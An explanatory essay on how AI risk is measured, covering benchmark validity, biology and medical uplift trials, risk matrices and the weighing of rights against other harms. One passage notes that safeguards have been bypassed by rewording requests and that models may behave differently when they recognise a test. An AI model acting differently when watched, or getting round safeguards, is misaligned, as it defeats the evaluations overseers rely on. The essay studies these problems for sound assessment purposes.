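Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for claims about the ability it is meant to test.

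A benchmark called "hacking ability" might consist of multiple-choice questions about network security. A model could do well by remembering textbooks or eliminating implausible answers, and still be unable to break into anything. Another might know the answers but lose points for formatting them incorrectly. Bean and colleagues give the example of math exams written for students without calculators. These exams use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

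Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% came with evidence that they measured what they were meant to (construct validity). The review stopped at 2024 and left out tests that companies had built for themselves, so these figures may not describe today's tests for dangerous capabilities, which outsiders have less opportunity to check.

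*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines what happened after such tests in 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering. Systems with strong benchmark scores were often not reliably useful in practice. One cause was "proxy displacement", in which people treat a convenient score as a measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. These cases cannot establish how common such failures are, but they show that they happen in several fields.

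### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Even a perfectly valid capability test measures only a hazard. Suppose 50 gangs each attack four hospitals a year and succeed 5% of the time, for a total of 10 successful attacks a year. A model that doubles their success rate would raise that to 20 if nothing else changed. But if every hospital also installed reliable backups, those 20 attacks might do less harm than the original 10. And if the model's safeguards kept the gangs from using it, there would still be 10 successful attacks, regardless of how high the model scored on the test.

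When an AI system acts on its own, its tendencies matter as well as its abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment would allow any harm to result. For example, an AI agent that knows how to delete a company's database can't do so without access to it.

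Company policies often express capability thresholds in phrases such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is how much a model improves what people can do. Nobody can check whether uplift is meaningful until someone specifies the people, the task, the tools they would otherwise use and the size of improvement that counts. If a model raises beginners' success rate from 1% to 3%, one assessor can report that it tripled their chances and another that it added only two percentage points.

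Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, specify most of these details for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The work comes mainly from Amazon. For biology, they define a non-expert as someone who has passed at least one relevant college-level course but has not completed a degree in the field. They compare using the model with using an ordinary search engine and other public tools, and they consider only attacks intended to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts who did not know which participants had used the model scored the participants' written plans, and the researchers compared the groups statistically.

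Plans written with the model's help sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The result of an assessment could therefore depend on whether a policy's criterion is that the model gives expert-level instructions or that it makes non-experts materially better at planning an attack.

According to Gupta and colleagues, company frameworks largely require uplift to be both statistically significant and "of meaningful magnitude". Statistical significance depends partly on the number of participants. With 50,000 people in each group, a rise in the success rate from 6% to 6.5% would be clearly significant, while with 75 in each group a rise from 6% to 12% would not. Someone still has to decide how large an improvement must be to matter, which depends on how much harm it would lead to.

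### The evaluation gap

Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap" and gives three main reasons for it.

Many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they claim to measure, which is a problem of construct validity. Models with good scores can also have problems that appear only in use. In one study, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way in which a system might fail, and people have got past safeguards simply by rewording a harmful request. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being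 tested.

Ziosi and colleagues add that most assessments examine a single model in isolation, and that few go beyond basic red-teaming to involve representative numbers of people. Testers therefore learn little about what a gang could do with a model.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven difficulties in measuring AI risk. The table illustrates them with a hospital chatbot.

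| Difficulty | Example |
|---|---|
| Third-party software, hardware and data | The company that supplies the model measures risk differently from the hospital, or does not disclose how it does so |
| Emergent risks | Patients start using the chatbot to adjust their own doses, which nobody planned for |
| Lack of reliable metrics | A count of complaints misses patients who never learn that the advice was wrong |
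| Different stages of a system's life | Results from before the launch no longer hold after an update |
| Real-world settings | Volunteers describe invented symptoms more clearly than frightened patients describe real ones |
| Inscrutability | Engineers cannot tell why the chatbot misjudged one case, so they do not know which others to check |
| Human baseline | Nurses ask questions and notice a patient's tone of voice, so a simple comparison of error rates may be unfair |

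In its AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising, NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Neither a company nor its critics can treat the lack of a measurement as evidence of how large the risk is.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test the evaluation gap directly by checking whether models that do well on biology questions also help people do biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to see whether models of that generation could help novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

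The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which group each participant was in. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

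Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference came closest to significance in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group completed the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they had not planned the analysis in advance.

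Results were very different for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a screen. Novices with language models, of roughly the same generation as in the laboratory trial, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, but the effect was large. Both studies measured "uplift in biology", but the result of either one would be a poor guide to the result of the other.

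The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but this does not show that the models were useless. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

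The trial did provide strong evidence against an effect as large as the one its researchers had planned for. At a success rate of 40.4%, about 31 people in the model group would have finished, but only four did. One of the researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record). Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about.

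The trial may have been easier than a real attack, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and some tasks were simpler. It may also have underestimated how much models can help, since participants were still learning to use them. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine.

The models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations and notebooks from one of the tasks. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped most of the others. But many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. In their final attempts, only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked.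 The success rate in the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), instead of 21% (12 of 56). The trial's measure of choosing correctly lacked construct validity, because participants could request the right materials without knowing which ones they were.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. No comparable laboratory trial of those models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices wrote plans with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. The study involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

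Even a large uplift in a future trial would not measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical repeat of the trial, in which models made novices five times as successful, with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is their judgement, but it is reasonable to expect outbreaks to increase less than laboratory success, since an attacker also needs motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

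### What capability tests are good for

Capability tests have practical advantages over trials. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR says companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planned deployment. They can run a benchmark in that time, and they can give every later model the same questions.

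Capability tests can also rule out some ways a model could cause harm, namely those that require an ability the model plainly lacks. For example, a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses will be little help to a novice who wants to make one. But a model that answers them well may still fail to help the novice, so a good score does not show that the model is dangerous. Ruling out a harm also requires testers to make a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, and the conclusion may no longer hold if other people later build tools that make the model more useful.

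Companies used to rule out serious biological risk when a model did poorly on relevant tests, but models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, so the results no longer clearly rule it out. Harder and more realistic tests can solve some of this problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. This benchmark is closer to real work, but reading data correctly is still only part of running an experiment.

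METR proposes using both methods. Researchers would run trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice, and companies would keep running benchmarks on each new model in between. If a trial revealed a danger, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it still controlled, but not on one whose weights it had already published. For those models, a trial six months after release may be too late.

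## Can different kinds of harm be put on one scale?

Even with perfect measurements, an assessor would not know how to compare a false accusation of theft with a missed heart attack. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) describes a case of the first kind of harm. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in its shops, and its many false matches led to accusations of theft against innocent customers, disproportionately people of colour. A false accusation is humiliating but rarely puts anyone in hospital, whereas a medical chatbot that misses an emergency can kill a patient. A regulator with one team of inspectors still has to weigh these harms against each other to decide which system to inspect first.

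### How harms differ

These two harms differ in type (one damages people's dignity, the other their health), in severity and in the number of people affected. It also matters whether the people at risk benefit. A patient who uses a chatbot takes a risk in return for a benefit, but a shopper gets little in return for having a camera scan their face. A company can reconsider an applicant whom its software wrongly rejected, but a patient's death is irreversible. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital within minutes, while carbon emissions from data centres do their damage over decades. A car crash is obvious at once, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Finally, some people cause harm on purpose, and stopping them takes different measures from preventing mistakes.

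*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, most of which concern how a harm comes about. The table applies them to two of the paper's examples.

| Dimension | Question | Attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | War that follows from a race to develop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | Intentional | Unintentional |
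| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Do humans or AI systems cause the harm? | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or from several interacting? | Single agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Does it follow a direct path, or involve feedback and cascades? | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does it fall mainly on those involved, or on third parties? | Internalised | Externalised |
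| Order | Is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order | Second-order |

The scheme helps in choosing remedies. Chin suggests that companies counter deliberate misuse by checking who their customers are and disrupting malicious use. Those measures would do little about a war between rival states, for which Chin recommends managing relations between the countries.

But the table doesn't show which of the two is worse. Its seven dimensions leave out severity, the number of people affected and reversibility, and Chin does not assign probabilities to the risks. Some of the labels are also disputable. Chin classes the weapons attack as "internalised", meaning that it mostly affects those directly involved, but most victims of a released virus would have no connection to the attacker or the AI.

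Any fixed list of harms can also hide concerns that are not on it. Cocito, Marquenie and De Hert (2024), in *Risk, Harm and Damage as Preset Rational Categories in AI Literature*, argue that ready-made categories can push aside people's feelings and concerns before anyone has looked into them. For example, patients might feel uneasy about a hospital chatbot long before anyone can say what harm it does, and a form with boxes only for injury, privacy and cost has nowhere to record their unease.

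### Weights and exchange rates

The usual way to combine different kinds of harm is to score each one, multiply each score by a weight that reflects its importance, and add the results. Suppose a panel scores two AI systems from 0 (no harm) to 10 (extreme harm). System X is a delivery robot that sometimes runs into people, and System Y is a surveillance network that needs large data centres.

| System | Injury | Rights | Environment | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 |
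|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |

With the first set of weights, X scores (0.6 × 8) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 5.8 and is the worse system, but Y is worse with the second set. The panel's members could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which system to restrict.

Weights work like exchange rates. Under the first set, one point of injury counts as much as three points on rights. Under the second, one point on rights counts as much as two and a half points of injury. Stating the weights as ratios makes them easier to argue about, because panel members asked only whether injury is "very important" will say yes, and they will say the same about rights.

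A weighted sum also assumes that the scores measure amounts. If the panel meant only that X causes worse injuries than Y, it could just as well have scored them 4 and 3 instead of 8 and 3. The order would be the same, but under the first set of weights X would total 3.4 and Y 4.0, making Y the worse system. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (Eight to Late, 2009) argues that both scores and weights can be highly subjective.

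This lets companies choose the method that suits them. The maker of X would prefer the second set of weights, and the maker of Y would prefer the first. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose a way of calculating risk that puts their systems in a less regulated category.

Money might seem less arbitrary than points, since people already use it to compare unlike things. Gasiola and colleagues accept that it can measure harm to some rights, such as the right to property, and note that courts have awarded damages for violations of others. In one case, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data was unlawfully sent to a country outside the EU.

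Such awards do not work as a price list for violations of rights. South Wales Police may have taken facial data from 500,000 people without their consent, according to MacLaren and colleagues, in trials that a British court later ruled unlawful. At €400 each, that would come to €200 million. But the €400 compensated one person for a different violation, and a court that awards damages does not permit anyone to violate the right again for the same amount. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

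### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid this arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a table with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors place each risk in a cell with a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that matrices were popular in fields from counterterrorism to highway construction, but little research had rigorously checked whether they improved decisions.

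Even a very simple risk matrix can rate a risk with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the assessor divides each scale at 0.5. Risks below 0.5 on both scales are low, risks above 0.5 on both are high, and the rest are medium. A risk with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 0.49 is then low, although its expected loss is 0.24. A risk with a probability of 0.51 and a severity of 0.10 is medium, although its expected loss is 0.051, about a fifth as much.

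The errors are worse when the likelier harms are also the milder ones. Suppose that each risk's probability and severity add up to 0.75. Every risk rated low then has an expected loss above 0.125, and every risk rated medium has one below 0.125. The matrix ranks every pair of risks from the two groups in the wrong order, so the organisation would do better to rank them at random. Real risks don't follow this pattern exactly, but AI systems do tend to make small mistakes often and disastrous ones rarely. A matrix with more cells reduces the errors but does not eliminate them, because each cell still covers a range of values.

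*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing risk matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a quick way to keep a workshop on track and focus managers on the highest priorities, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Talbot's defense is reasonable when experts know only that something is "unlikely", since a more precise number would not reflect any extra knowledge. But they can still write down the range of probabilities they mean by "unlikely", which would expose many of the bad comparisons.

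Using a matrix also requires comparing unlike harms. Someone has to define the severity levels, for example by deciding that "major" means one death, a leak of 10,000 medical records or €5 million in damage. That definition treats the three harms as equally severe, and the people who later fill in the matrix may never notice that they have accepted this judgement.

### Can benefits make up for a violation of rights?

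Comparing harms by weighted scores or in money assumes that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Many human rights scholars reject this. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, write that the traditional legal approach treats a right as either respected or violated. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that fundamental rights often have no common measure, and that nobody should balance human dignity against other rights. It adds that once some risks are quantified, people may ignore the rest.

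A hiring case shows why adding up gains and losses can seem wrong. MacLaren and colleagues report that software used by iTutorGroup, an English-tutoring company, automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women over 55 or men over 60. Suppose such software also saved 10,000 younger applicants a week of waiting. If each of 200 unfair rejections counts as 20 points of harm and each week saved as 1 point of benefit, the software does 4,000 points of harm and 10,000 of good, so on this scale it is a success. The older applicants could reply that they had a right to fair consideration, and that saving other people time was no reason to take it away.

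*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction. In a pure risk-benefit assessment, all interests, including economic ones, are on the same level, and assessors can trade one for another. In a rights-based assessment, a high risk to fundamental rights is unacceptable unless the law makes a specific exception.

Critics say the AI Act is too close to the first approach. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, trace its design to rules for products such as toys, medical devices and fertilisers, and argue that protecting rights was a secondary concern. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) likewise describes the Act's acceptance of "residual risk" as the language of product safety, "not a bill of rights". A draft European standard described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental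 rights together, and aims for "an acceptable level of risk". But an acceptable rate of racial discrimination is much harder to defend than an acceptable rate of electric shocks from toasters.

However, nobody can completely eliminate risks to rights, as MacLaren, Yeung and colleagues recognise. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that a draft requirement for companies to reduce risks "as far as possible" would be unworkable if interpreted narrowly. A company can almost always pay for one more test or one more reviewer, so it would never know when it had done enough.

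Gasiola and colleagues argue that protecting rights and quantifying risk are compatible, and even depend on each other. Unless regulators intervene in every AI system, they need a way to choose which ones. An agency that can audit only 10 of 40 systems has to put some ahead of others. Courts also compare conflicting rights, and they judge how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it was proportionate. Gasiola and colleagues suggest building a scale from such decisions. If courts treat interference A as more serious than B, and B as more serious than C, assessors can put the three in order. They could not tell from the order alone whether one A is worse than three Cs.

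The argument from limited budgets is convincing as a case for setting priorities, but it does not show that benefits can make up for rights violations. An agency that audits hiring software first has decided only where to start, just as a doctor who treats the sicker of two patients first does not think the other has lost the right to treatment. Still, the distinction matters less if the money runs out every year before the agency reaches the last 30 systems. People whose rights those systems violate will get no protection, even though nobody decided that the violations were acceptable.

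### Alternatives to a single total

One alternative is to report a separate profile for each kind of harm and leave out the total. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary guide to assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, largely takes this approach. For each area of concern and each affected group, assessors consider how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, whether it could be reversed, and how likely it is. The guide allows scoring and risk matrices, and has assessors consider whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. But they also consider whether a use is simply incompatible with human rights, and the guide puts avoiding harm ahead of compensating people afterwards. Malgieri and Santos also propose several separate measures, because they see interferences with rights as a spectrum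 that runs from ordinary social contact to outright violation.

Profiles prevent a good score on one dimension from hiding a bad score on another, and sometimes they are enough to rank systems. A third system, Z, that scored 9 on injury, 7 on rights and 6 on environment would be worse than both X and Y on every dimension, so it would rank worst under any weights. But the profiles of X and Y do not show which of the two is worse, and readers will probably apply their own weights without saying so. Filling in the profiles also takes skill. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas, and its report *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) says that many did not know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

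Multi-criteria analysis still uses weights, but lets people challenge them. The participants agree on a list of criteria, score each option, and choose weights by discussing specific trade-offs. They then vary the weights to see whether the ranking changes. Suppose that, in comparing X and Y, they split the weight not given to injury equally between rights and environment. X is then the worse system whenever the weight on injury is above 0.375. Someone who wants a weight of 0.4 and someone who wants 0.7 can therefore agree that X is worse without agreeing on the weight. If a third person wants 0.3, the group at least knows that the disagreement affects the result.

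Overlapping criteria can cause double counting here too, for example if "privacy" and "dignity" are listed separately. The method also doesn't answer the objection about rights. Effects on rights can be scored; *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, for example, assigns numbers to effects on specific rights. But once those numbers go into a weighted sum, a large enough improvement in something else can offset harm to a right.

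Minimum standards prevent this by setting a limit for each dimension, so that a good score on one can't make up for exceeding the limit on another. If the limits were 7 for injury and 5 for rights, X would fail on injury and Y on rights, whatever the weights. Limits suit people who think some violations are never acceptable. But a system that scores 5.1 on rights fails even if it is harmless in every other way, while one that scores just under every limit passes. Limits also can't rank the systems that pass, and they are little help when every option fails. For example, a hiring program might exceed the limit for discrimination, but so might the human recruiters it would replace.

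Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which assessors look at how severe a harm would be and estimate its probability only if it is severe enough. This saves effort, because probabilities are often the hardest part to estimate. But assessors then discard mild harms at the first step, even if they are almost certain to happen to a great many people.

Because these methods have different weaknesses, it makes sense to use them in sequence. A city choosing among five surveillance systems could first reject any that breach a limit on rights or safety. It could then drop any system that is worse than another on every dimension, and use weights only to compare the rest. If the choice between the last two still depends on the weights, more testing is unlikely to settle it. The elected council, not the company selling the system, should then decide how much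 privacy matters compared with injury.

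## How do the type of system and its setting change the risk?

Many AI systems have no single purpose, unlike the surveillance systems a city might compare, which all do the same job. A model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another.

### Countable errors and open-ended uses

A spam filter's errors are as easy to count as those of a program that reads X-rays. Suppose engineers test a filter on 8,000 genuine emails and 2,000 spam emails that people have already sorted. If it blocks 8 of the genuine emails and lets through 100 of the spam emails, its error rates are 0.1% and 5%. The engineers can repeat the count every month, and they can make the filter stricter or looser to reduce one kind of error, though this increases the other. The setting still matters, because losing a newsletter is a nuisance, but losing a laboratory result could delay someone's treatment. Even so,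 a clinic that knows the error rates and the kind of email it receives can work out most of the risk.

Nobody can test a general-purpose language model on a sample drawn from all its uses, because there is no complete list of uses to sample from. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, call such models "multi-hazard systems". The same model can misdiagnose a patient, lose an investor's money or help someone write malware. They also class these models as experimental technologies, van de Poel's term for technologies that have been used too little for people to judge their risks from experience. An assessment before release will miss the uses that nobody foresaw, and even if it is redone after an accident to cover what went wrong, the next accident may come from a different use.

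Even a foreseeable misuse can be hard to quantify. In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati note that anyone can predict that someone will try to trick a code-writing model into producing malware. It is unclear how an assessor could assign a probability to this misuse before the model is widely used.

A company can avoid much of the difficulty of assessing a system's risks by restricting what the system can do. The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a hypothetical system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". Its underlying model might be able to write malware, but users couldn't obtain any, and engineers could count the system's errors as they would a spam filter's. The restriction also removes nearly everything that customers pay for in a general-purpose model, so companies have a commercial reason to loosen it.

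### Tools, updates and open weights

Giving a model tools and permissions can raise the risk without changing the model. Suppose a shop's chatbot drafts replies to refund requests and misreads 1 request in 1,000. An employee checks the drafts and catches nine out of ten mistakes, so 1 customer in 10,000 gets the wrong refund. If the shop then lets the chatbot issue refunds itself, wrong refunds become ten times as common, even though the model's test scores would stay the same. If the chatbot can also change delivery addresses, the same misreading can send a parcel to a stranger. An assessor therefore needs a list of the system's permissions as well as the model's test scores.

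An update changes the model even though the product looks the same to its users. The new version may make more errors even though the supplier's usual tests show nothing wrong, as happened with the models trained to sound warmer. It may also be safer, in which case the old assessment overstates the risk. Either way, the hospital has to repeat its own tests, and it can do so in time only if the supplier announces the change.

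When a developer releases a model's weights, it also gives up control of the setting in which the model is used. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that the developer of a closed model can monitor queries and identify malicious users afterwards. They consider this much easier than building a model that refuses every harmful request, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account instead of judging each query alone. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, and the assessment has to cover settings that other people will create later.

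Open release also helps assessors. Zanotti and colleagues observe that malfunctions are harder to predict in proprietary software, whereas outside researchers can examine the inner workings of an open model. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that developers had published little reliable evidence of how well their monitoring worked, so in 2024 it was hard to say how much safety a developer gave up by releasing the weights.

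### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Zanotti and colleagues separate the effect of a system from the effect of its setting by dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, as research on natural disasters does. Risk requires all three, so a volcanic eruption on an empty island, for example, harms nobody.

Zanotti and colleagues apply this division to several kinds of AI. With a program that detects skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, because a cancer it misses can kill the patient, even though the program may be more accurate than a doctor. The main concern with a recommender system, which chooses the videos, products or advertisements people see online, is exposure. A single bad suggestion rarely does much harm, but the system influences nearly everyone on a popular platform, so even slight effects on privacy or addiction add up.

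The main concern with social robots, which respond to people's emotions, is that the people they deal with are unusually easy to harm. Some of these robots work with older people in care or with children who have autism. The concern remains even though the robots usually work in small, supervised settings and most of their errors are social, such as misreading a feeling.

Dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability is useful because each component suggests a different remedy. Governments removed a hazard when they banned asbestos. Engineers who find cracks in a bridge can reduce exposure by closing it, and antivirus software makes computer users less vulnerable. An assessor who has only a probability and a severity for each harm can calculate the expected harm, but may not see which remedy would work best.

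The choice of remedy can affect how much harm is prevented. In an invented example, a recommender system shows gambling advertisements to a million people, 1% of whom have a gambling problem. Among those 10,000 people, 1 in 500, or 20 people, lose their savings as a result. Among the other 990,000, the rate is 1 in 100,000, or about 10 people. Halving the audience at random would prevent about 15 of the 30 losses. Hiding the advertisements only from people with a gambling problem would prevent 20, and 99% of the audience would still see them.

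The three cases describe typical settings, and the main concern can change in other settings. A skin-cancer program is much less hazardous in a clinic that biopsies every doubtful mole than as a phone app for people who will not see a doctor. Vulnerability depends on circumstances as well as age. Zanotti and colleagues extend the usual list of vulnerable groups to include people who use AI in situations that make them vulnerable, such as education. A healthy adult who wakes at night with chest pain, for example, is vulnerable while the pain lasts.

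Zanotti and colleagues concede that nobody can directly reduce an unspecified hazard, such as a misuse that no one has thought of. In their second paper, they add that assessors who do not know what people will use a general-purpose model for also cannot say who will be exposed or how vulnerable those people will be.

Zanotti and colleagues suggest keeping such models out of areas where a mistake could be fatal, limiting the number of early users, and monitoring the results. This is sensible because these precautions don't require knowing exactly how a model will fail. But they admit that a small trial may not reveal problems that appear only in wide use, while a larger trial puts more people at risk. Keeping a general-purpose chatbot out of medicine is also difficult, because anyone can ask it about a symptom. Surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*,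 by Bean, Payne and colleagues, found that about one in six American adults already consulted chatbots for health information at least once a month.

### A trial of medical advice with 1,298 people

Bean and colleagues ran the study behind the one-in-three success rate that Scientific American reported. They tested whether a model that can identify an illness can also help an ordinary person do so. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best of five responses to each scenario, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

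Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

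| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The fourth group provides a baseline for the one-in-three figure. Its members had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model, and they chose the right response about as often. So the models did not help people work out what was wrong or decide what to do.

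Conversations went wrong at two points. When the models had the full scenario, they almost always named a relevant condition, but in conversations with participants they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. One reason was that participants left out necessary information, as they did at the start of 16 of 30 sampled conversations. Then, even when the model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer roughly half the time. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one without medical training.

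The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without real users did not predict these problems. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results in each scenario showed no relationship to those of the human users.

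The participants were imagining an illness. Someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. The three models are also more than two years old and much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Would newer models do better?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a like-for-like repeat of the trial with newer models. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether the people using them would also do better. Related studies suggest that this depends heavily on who is asking and how the system gets its information.

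Users with medical training seem to benefit much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases differed from those in the British trial, so training may not explain all of the difference between the two trials' results. Training does not remove the danger, however. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians became more accurate with a model's help but also relied on some of its mistakes. They did not know that the researchers had included cases in which the model was wrong.

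A system can make up for some of the user's lack of training by asking better questions. Doctors learn a great deal this way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors made a diagnosis after reading a referral letter and asking about the patient's history. This diagnosis matched the final one in 66 of 80 cases.

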